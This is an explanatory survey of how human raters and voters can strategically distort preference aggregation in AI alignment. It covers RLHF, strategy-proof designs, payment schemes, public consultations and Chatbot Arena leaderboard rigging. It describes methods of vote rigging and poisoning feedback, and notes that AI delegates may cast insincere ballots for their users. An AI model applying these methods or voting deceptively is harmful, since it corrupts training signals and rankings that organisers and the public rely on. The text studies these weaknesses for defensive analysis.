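When raters report honestly, b gets the highest score. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer b to a, although only 40 per cent do, because it gives each answer a single score and cannot fit both that 40 per cent and every rater's preference for b over c. If two of the three groups that favour a falsely choose c whenever they compare it with b, then a gets the highest score and training favours it.

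If only one group lies, *a* and *b* tie. With 1,000 raters, 201 must lie to put *a* ahead, so a lone rater could not change the result here.

The choice of pairs can affect the result as much as lying does. If the developer never shows b against c, then a, which wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, gets the highest score even if every rater is honest. The Borda result doesn't cover this case because the pairs are no longer drawn uniformly.

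### How strongly the model follows the scores

The example assumes that the trained model always gives the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that instead chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. Suppose it faces each pair from a, b and c equally often. By the equation above, the chance that it gives an answer is then that answer's share of the 15 Borda points. When two groups lie, b's share falls from 7/15 to 5/15, c's rises from 2/15 to 4/15, and a's stays the same, so the lie only moves probability from the liars' second choice to their last.

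On average, such a model acts as if it drew a rater at random for each question and followed her choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF of this kind is strategy-proof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If each rater's weight also stays the same across questions, the method is equivalent to random dictatorship.

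In practice, training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model is equally likely to give each answer, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. The table compares these possibilities, with rounded percentages.

| How the model chooses | Chances of a, b, c with honest raters | Chances of a, b, c if two groups lie |
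|---|---|---|
| Between a random pair, by the predicted probabilities | 40, 47, 13 | 40, 33, 27 |
| With a strong penalty (τ = 1) | 38, 51, 11 | 43, 33, 25 |
| With a weak penalty (τ = 0.1) | 5, 95, 0 | 93, 6, 0 |
| Always the highest score | 0, 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

Suppose the liars' utilities are 1 for a, v for b and 0 for c. With the strong penalty, their lie helps them only if v is below about 0.26. With the weak penalty, it helps them for almost any v below 1. A weaker penalty lets the model follow the scores more closely, which gives these raters more reason to lie.

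Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF stops being strategy-proof when raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, often picking the worse of two answers they like almost equally. A rater can then gain by acting as if her preferences were stronger than they are, and her gain grows with the exaggeration. She can exaggerate just by choosing her preferred answer more consistently, which few people would call lying.

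### What one strategic rater can do

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, but Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. In their model, an answer has d measurable features, such as brevity or warmth, and each of k raters has her own weight for every feature. Her utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. She compares n pairs of answers chosen by the developer, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights.

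The method should maximise the raters' average utility, and it is strategy-proof if such lies never raise a rater's expected utility.

One existing method estimates each rater's weights and looks for the answer with the highest total utility, using cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two raters and two answers to show that this method is not strategy-proof. To make their example concrete, suppose rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

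| | Brevity | Warmth | Total utility if both are honest | Total if rater 1 claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 gets 0.5 from a and 0.75 from b. She falsely reports a weight of −1 on warmth, which cancels rater 2's support for a, so the method chooses b. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

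One such lie can do great harm. Suppose nine raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and a tenth cares only about seeing a certain brand name, also with a weight of 1. Answer a scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for the brand name and 0.995 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, a wins by 8.91 to 0.1. Now suppose the method accepts weights of up to 9 and the tenth rater always chooses the answer with more bullet points. The method treats this consistency as a very strong preference and gives her a weight of 9 for bullet points. Answer b then wins by 8.955 to 8.91. She gains 0.1, and each of the other nine loses 0.99.

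Kleine Buening and colleagues use the general form of this example to prove that a single lying rater can destroy almost all of the possible welfare. They define welfare as the average of the raters' utilities, but their proof uses the sum, so the loss they state should be divided by the number of raters. The corrected loss is still almost the entire amount of welfare the group could have had.

The example also depends on how much the liar can exaggerate. She claims a weight nine times as large as anyone really has. If the other nine also had weights of 9, answer a would get a total of 80.19 and her lie would fail. A limit closer to people's real weights would therefore block this particular lie.

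### What strategy-proofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then ask how well a strategy-proof method can do. They prove that in the worst case its average utility falls short of the best possible by at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

in examples where the best possible average is close to 1. The method therefore achieves at most 1/k of what a method without this restriction could. With five raters that is 20 per cent, and with 100 it is 1 per cent. More data does not help.

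The proof turns RLHF into an election in which each rater gets a utility of 1 from her favourite answer, almost 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof method that does not use chance must have a dictator or only two possible outcomes. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method still picks her favourite. The average utility among k raters is then about 1/k, whereas her second choice would give almost 1. A method with only two possible outcomes gives almost no utility when every rater ranks both below her top two.

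For methods that use chance, the proof gives each rater a different favourite and all of them the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice, so it also gets about 1/k. But the proof assumes that a strategy-proof method must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes, and Gibbard's theorem allows others. One such method picks a rater at random and tosses a coin between her top two answers. No rater can gain by lying, and the method picks the shared second choice half the time. It also falls to about 1/k if each rater has two favourites of her own above the shared answer. The bound may therefore still be correct, but the published example does not prove it.

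Random dictatorship may lose much less utility in real disagreements than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the best possible total utility when a few people feel strongly about something that most others weakly oppose. They did not find this pattern in four data sets of people's judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 raters). In each data set, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible total. Some of the chatbot raters were still worse off under random dictatorship than with a model that chose at random, and the same was true of ordinary RLHF and the method that maximised total utility.

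### Taking the median

To get around their own bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what the AI model can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from her own comparisons, using the weights that make her choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. It adds a margin of error, which gives a set of plausible weights for each rater.
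3. It considers every way of picking one plausible set of weights per rater, and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature.
4. It calculates how well each possible way of answering does under the least favourable of these medians, and picks the one that does best.

The added assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently. The model should then have as much of a feature as possible if the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. In effect, a separate majority vote decides between more and less of each feature. As with the median tax rate, a rater on the losing side cannot change the result by exaggerating. If the algorithm had the exact reported weights, it would be strategy-proof.

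Without this assumption, the median can fail. Suppose the model can give only answers a and b from the earlier table, and three raters have these weights:

| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the median weights, a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.375, so the algorithm picks a. Rater 1 prefers b, which is worth 1.5 to her, while a is worth 1.25. If she claims not to care about warmth, its median weight falls to 0, a's score falls to 0.25, and b wins. A model may be able to vary brevity and warmth separately, but it cannot make an answer both very short and very thorough.

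Even with the assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategy-proof, because it has to estimate the weights, and an error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. With probability at least 1−δ, the most that rater i can gain by lying is

$$\text{constant}\times\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater therefore halves the limit. The number κ gets smaller as a rater's comparisons better cover everything the model might do. Most guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best way of answering, but here the comparisons must cover other ways too, because a rater who lies might push the model towards any of them.

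If the raters are honest, the average utility falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+\text{constant}\times k\,C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is smaller the better the comparisons cover the best way of answering. The same limit holds if each rater uses any strategy that is at least as good for her as every other, whatever the others do. She might then exaggerate her weights but would not reverse their signs.

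The second term grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same, or about eight times as many in total. The method therefore works better with a small panel whose members each make many comparisons than with a large crowd whose members each make only a few.

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average. According to the paper, it disappears as the number of raters grows. This is true only if the median of people's weights is close to their average, and the supporting lemma does not account for skewed opinions.

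Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, who badly need the information. If 80 per cent of users give this information a weight of −1 and 20 per cent give it a weight of 10, the average weight is 1.2, so the assistant should include it. The median is −1 however many users it asks, so an assistant that used the median would leave the information out. Ordinary RLHF makes the same mistake, because four out of five comparisons go against the information.

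### Paying raters

Payments can discourage exaggeration while still taking into account how strongly people feel, as with the two neighbours and their shed. A standard scheme from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the loss her report causes the others.

Suppose the three people who rated two alternatives between 0 and 1 measure their utilities in dollars. The totals were 1.4 for a and 1.5 for b. If person 1 exaggerates and gets a chosen, she gains 0.2. But the other two together value a at 0.7 and b at 1.0, so she has to pay the 0.3 they lose, which leaves her 0.1 worse off than if she had told the truth.

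Several designs apply this kind of reasoning to AI training, but they make different assumptions about what the participants want. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who gives a probability to each possible answer instead of choosing one. Her payoff depends on how close the combined opinion is to her own, minus any cost that the mechanism imposes on her. If the combined opinion is a simple average, she has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four raters give an answer 40 per cent and her true opinion is 60. If she reports 60, the average is 44 per cent, but if she reports 100, it is 52, which is closer to her own view. Park and colleagues set the cost of each report so that honesty is best for her.

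*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers participants who each supply a whole reward model. Training maximises the weighted sum of their valuations of the final model, minus a penalty for moving away from the original. When participants don't know their own reward models exactly, the amount they could gain by misreporting is proportional to their error.

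*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) applies the idea to advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Its method generates many candidate replies. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of each reply approaches its chance under the original model multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, where r is now the reward that the advertisers report.

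| Design | Who reports | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Raters | A combined opinion close to their own, at low cost |
| Sun and colleagues | Owners of reward models | A final model that scores well on their own reward model |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Advertisers | Replies that their own reward function scores highly |

VCG payments require that participants value outcomes in money and that a dollar is worth the same to each of them. This is reasonable for advertisers, who can work out what a mention of their product is worth. Raters would find it much harder to put a price on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and a dollar may matter more to a poor rater than to a rich one. The required payments could also exceed a rater's wages. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

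*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback from crowd workers over many rounds and combines it using weights. The workers want long-term influence or payment. The platform aims to make honesty more rewarding than lying over all the rounds, and to shrink its average loss per round, compared with the best it could have done, to zero. This gives a worker a reason to protect her future influence, but only if she expects to stay.

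An older approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests it for RLHF because nobody can check a matter of taste against the facts. The simplest version pays a bonus for agreement, which can make people lie. In Election 1, 60 per cent of the raters prefer a to b. A rater who prefers b and knows this has a 60 per cent chance of a bonus if she chooses a, but only 40 per cent if she answers honestly. If every rater chooses the answer more likely to earn the bonus, the comparisons show unanimous support for a. More elaborate versions, such as the Bayesian truth serum, correct for this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted.

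### Do raters care about the result?

A rater who is paid to compare answers is more likely to be careless than strategic. She may never use the finished chatbot, and even if she has opinions about it, her comparisons are a small part of the data. She also usually doesn't know how the other raters have voted or how the developer will combine their choices.

This objection is weaker when the raters have something to gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators, users and red-teamers (who try to make models misbehave to find their weaknesses) may all want to steer the model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from a chatbot's own users, who will be affected by the result. Each rater also has far more influence on a panel of ten specialists than in a crowd of thousands, and a company or political movement could coordinate its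 members' ratings. Even a tiny influence can seem valuable to a sincere rater who believes that millions of people will read the model's answers.

Raters may also learn enough to manipulate the result. Developers often collect comparisons in several rounds, using answers from the latest version of the model. If most of these answers resemble b, a rater can guess that b is ahead, much as she could from a poll that names the winner. In the Borda example, a supporter of a can then tell that b is the answer to bury.

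The evidence that raters misreport their preferences is much weaker than the evidence that they sometimes could. Siththaranjan et al. and Kleine Buening et al. derive the incentive from theory and do not observe raters acting on it. Park et al. mention that people may give extreme scores on rating websites to pull the average towards their own view. People did lie in Kube and Puppe's laboratory committees, but they had a direct financial interest in the winner.

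Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistencies in raters' answers in two data sets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. Such a rater has no true ranking to misreport, so her inconsistency is not evidence of strategy.

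Checks for inconsistency may also miss strategic raters. The two groups that bury b in the Borda example always choose a over b, a over c and c over b. These choices fit the ranking a, c, b, so the groups look like careful raters who dislike b.

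## 2023–2026: public consultations, rankings and AI delegates

Besides asking raters to compare answers for training, developers can learn what people want from AI by asking the public to vote on written principles, ranking models by users' votes, or letting software infer what each person wants and act on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, argues that developers should use voting theory when they combine people's judgements, and identifies strategic feedback as one of the problems they then face. How serious this problem is depends on what people report, what they know about one another and whether they can act in blocs.

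### Voting on a chatbot's principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became rules. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, for example that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

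The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant, offensive and unintelligible statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score was essentially the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.27, so the method favours statements that both groups like. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements, reworded the results as instructions and trained a model on the 75 principles that remained.

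Huang and colleagues report no strategic voting, so the following examples show only what their method would have rewarded. If the opinion groups and the cut-off had been fixed in advance, nobody could have gained by voting falsely on a statement. Each statement would have been either included or excluded, and a false vote could only have pushed that result away from what the voter wanted. But the statements competed for a limited number of places, so a participant might have voted against one she mildly liked to make room for one she cared about more.

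The groups also depended on the votes. Suppose 91 of the 100 voters in the larger group and 32 of the 40 in the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.728, just enough to get in. One of the nine voters in the larger group who don't agree could keep it out by voting like the smaller group on other statements. If the software then moves her to that group, the shares become 91/99 and 32/41, and the score falls to 0.717, too low to get in. Her false votes may not hurt her, because the statements that divide the groups most will probably miss the cut-off anyway.

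To find this lie, she would have to know how the groups were voting and where the cut-off would fall. Participants saw statements that others had written, but Huang and colleagues do not mention showing them vote totals. Nobody could have known the exact cut-off in advance, because it depended on how many ideas the most popular statements contained. But a single vote had far more weight than in a national election, since the 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each.

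Blocs would have found it hard to take over the consultation. A survey company recruited participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, so a campaign could not send its own supporters. A movement supported by one per cent of adults would have had about ten people in the sample. Submitting the same idea in many versions would not have helped much, because the researchers merged similar statements, reducing six about avoiding harm to three, for example.

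A strategic voter also had little to gain. Participants agreed about most statements, and the median score was 0.70. The trained model performed about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but showed less social bias. When two principles conflicted, the researchers left the trade-off to the model, so getting a principle onto the list did not guarantee that the model would follow it.

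### Rankings that a company interprets

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read at least five prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. They did not comment on the Spec itself. A language model instructed to apply the Spec ranked the same answers, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Where the two disagreed most, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants.

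This procedure isn't a voting rule, because no fixed formula leads from the rankings to the new text. Gibbard's theorem on game forms still applies if we count the reviewers as one player. They can impose any outcome, whatever the public reports, so they are the dictator that the theorem allows. But members of the public still have a reason to be strategic if the reviewers take their rankings into account, as in the earlier example, where one voter may either name the winner or let the others decide by a Borda count.

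A participant might exaggerate her disagreement with the Spec to attract the reviewers' attention. Suppose she ranks four answers a, b, c, d and expects the Spec to favour the order b, a, c, d. Her honest ranking differs from the Spec's on one of the six pairs of answers. If she moves b to last place, her ranking differs on three. But reviewers who believe her may then favour c or d over b, although she prefers b to both, and her written explanation would have to support the lie. OpenAI does not report that anyone did this, or that participants could see one another's rankings.

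A repeat of either consultation would be easier to manipulate because both teams published the participants' responses. People in a second round on the same questions could use those responses as a nearly exact poll. More rounds seem likely, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

### Ranking models by users' votes

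On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score. As with reward models, this amounts to a Borda count under suitable conditions. But here anyone can vote, and voters can see from the published ranking which models are close to one another. AI companies also have a commercial interest in the result.

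Two studies from 2025 simulated dishonest voting offline, using the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving the fifth-ranked model up one place took 322 votes, and moving it to first place took 3,127. The dishonest voter voted only when the promoted model came up, so casting the 3,127 votes took about 206,000 prompts. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) considered a voter who also votes falsely on pairs of other models, because those votes change the scores of the promoted model's rivals. Hundreds of such votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation a model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

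The first study is mainly about extra ballots. A fan who sincerely preferred the fifth-ranked model's answers every time would have the same effect by casting the same thousands of votes. Min and colleagues' voter also casts extra ballots, but many of them are false in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When she votes on two other models, she chooses whichever result helps her favourite, even if she thinks the other answer is better. This resembles burying a rival under the Borda count.

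Limits on how often each person can vote defend against extra ballots. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and more tests to keep out bots. These measures make an attack by one person much more expensive, but they would not stop thousands of real people from each casting a few false votes. When the first study appeared, the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

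Small numbers of votes matter because many models are almost equally popular. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the first-ranked model at the time won only 58 per cent of its comparisons with the 20th. Those 19 places span eight percentage points, or about 0.4 points each. A win rate measured from 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or four places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change the top of the ranking, and that rankings on other platforms, including ones for web design and search, were similarly fragile.

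Somebody can also change the ranking without casting a false vote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 votes from the site on 55 models.

| What somebody adds | Does it require false votes? | Largest rise for the favoured model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 votes chosen to help the model | Yes | 20 places |
| Up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suit the model | No | 15 places |
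| Ten copies of another model | No | 15 places |
| Copies and suitable prompts together | No | 45 places |

Adding copies usually moved a model by one to seven places, so the largest rises are not typical. Raising a model two or three places with false votes took fewer than 2,000 votes, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. The site's main ranking of text models has more than five million votes, so moving a model there would take many more false votes.

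Election 1 shows how adding a candidate can help another. Three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. If only a and b stand, a wins by three votes to two. If c also stands and everyone votes honestly, the Borda count elects b, because all five voters rank b above c but only three rank a above c. A supporter of b could therefore gain by nominating c. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proves that Bradley–Terry rankings are vulnerable to added copies of a model even if all users have the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly.

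Companies can also submit several versions of a model for private testing before release. According to Fleisig and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this gives some companies an advantage. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company may test several versions. If a company tested ten equally good versions and kept the highest score, that score would be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Arena's rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, treat a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes correct a score that was high by chance, but they don't prevent the problem with added candidates.

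Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by models that rank low. With this change, the largest rise caused by added copies dropped from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They suggest countering one-sided prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which would require someone to decide which prompts are similar.

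### Inferring values from behaviour

An AI system could infer what people want from their behavior instead of asking them to vote. Gibbard's theorem on game forms would still apply, because it covers any actions that determine an outcome, whether people fill in ballots, click on links or order food. People who know how the system works may therefore have a reason to act differently.

Suppose a program records what five colleagues eat, infers how each of them ranks three caterers, and hires the caterer with the highest Borda score for the next 100 lunches. The colleagues have the same rankings as the voters in Election 1. One of them ranks a, b, c and gets a utility of 1 from a lunch by a, 0.6 from one by b and 0 from one by c. If she orders what she likes, the program hires b. If she orders from c on the ten days when only b and c are available, the program infers that she ranks a, c, b and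 hires a. She loses 10 × 0.6 = 6 in utility on those ten days and gains 100 × 0.4 = 40 over the next 100 lunches.

Filling in a false ballot requires no sacrifice, whereas to mislead the program she had to eat ten lunches she disliked. That sacrifice can be enough to keep people honest. If the program watched 100 such choices and then hired a caterer for only ten lunches, she would lose 60 and gain 4 by pretending. Clicks and ratings are much easier to fake, so a system that learns from them is less protected against pretending.

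People who don't know that a program is monitoring them, or how it uses the data it collects, have no reason to disguise their preferences. This protection disappears once they find out. The theorem would not apply to a system that could detect people's true preferences however they behaved, because they would have no way to mislead it.

### Delegates that vote for people

A person could also tell an AI delegate what she wants and let it vote for her. Even if the delegate votes strategically, she may still need to be strategic herself. The delegates and the voting rule together form one larger rule that turns people's instructions into a winner, as in the argument for the revelation principle. If this larger rule doesn't use chance, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that someone can sometimes gain by giving her own delegate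 false instructions.

This can happen even if each delegate does its best for the person it represents. Suppose two delegates use plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, and both can see both people's instructions. Person 1 ranks c, a, b and person 2 ranks b, c, a. If the delegates vote for c and b, the tie-break elects b, so person 1's delegate votes for a instead. This elects a, person 2's last choice. But if person 2 tells her delegate that she ranks c, b, a, both delegates can safely vote for c, and she gets her second choice. Her false instructions commit her delegate to c, whereas a promise to vote for c herself would not have been credible, because once person 1 voted for c, she would have preferred to vote for b.

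If each delegate sees only its own instructions and plays its part in a Bayesian equilibrium, it is an equilibrium for people to be honest with their delegates. The delegates may then cast false ballots for them, in which case the organiser doesn't get an accurate record of what people want, and the outcome may differ from the one that honest ballots would produce.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, give three reasons why software voters make manipulation a bigger problem. An expert can write a voting program once and copy it for many people, including those who would not have worked out a strategy themselves. Software also has more computing power than people for finding effective lies. Finally, software is likely to vote in more anonymous settings, where voters may have fewer scruples because nobody who knows their real opinions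 will see how they vote.

Copying can create blocs, which are far more likely than single voters to change a close result. The users of a popular delegate program could form such a bloc without ever meeting. But if identical programs don't account for one another, too many may cast the same insincere ballot and overshoot, as in the earlier Borda example. A company that runs all the delegates could avoid this by choosing how many of them vote insincerely.

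Conitzer and colleagues studied whether computational difficulty could prevent such manipulation. They considered coalitions whose members' votes have different weights, as delegates' votes might if the delegates represent different numbers of people. Depending on the voting rule, manipulation becomes hard with three, four or seven candidates, or never does. As with the earlier hardness results, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most elections.

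### Choosing whose values count at random

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie, so a delegate can simply vote for its user's favourite. Its main disadvantages for AI systems are that it can miss good compromises and that its results are unpredictable.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed a way for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right to compromise between theories. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates can bargain before they vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

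In the earlier example, one voter's utilities for a, b and c were 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other's were 0, 0.9 and 1. Two equal groups of delegates with these utilities could agree to vote for b, which would give each group 0.9 instead of the 0.5 it would expect if each voted for its favourite.

But bargaining gives the groups a reason to lie again. Suppose the first group claims that b is worth only 0.4 to it. It can refuse to support b and demand a lottery that picks a with probability one sixth and b with probability five sixths. This deal is worth as much as the random draw by the group's claimed utilities. The second group would accept, because the deal gives it 0.75 instead of 0.5. The first group really gets about 0.917, slightly more than the 0.9 it would have got from b, while the second group gets 0.15 less than it would have from b. This may not matter in one person's deliberations,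 since she has no obvious reason to misrepresent the theories to herself, but it would matter if the delegates represented people with competing interests.

The second disadvantage is unpredictability. Conitzer and colleagues warn that choosing at random may make the decision too noisy, and that a randomised rule can give voters opportunities to lie that they would not have had under a deterministic one. Random dictatorship doesn't create these opportunities, but its results are extremely noisy.

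A developer could pick one person at random and train a model on her values, or pick a new person at random for each question. Suppose one per cent of people hold some extreme view. If the developer picks only one person, there is a 1 in 100 chance that this view will determine every answer. If the developer picks a new person for each of 1,000 questions, the view would determine about ten answers, and two users who asked the same question might get contradictory advice.

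Removing unacceptable answers before the draw would prevent the worst results. As long as the list of permitted answers did not depend on people's reports, they would still have no reason to lie, because each could name her favourite on the list. But whoever drew up the list would have considerable power over the outcome, as OpenAI did when it chose the four answers that participants could rank.
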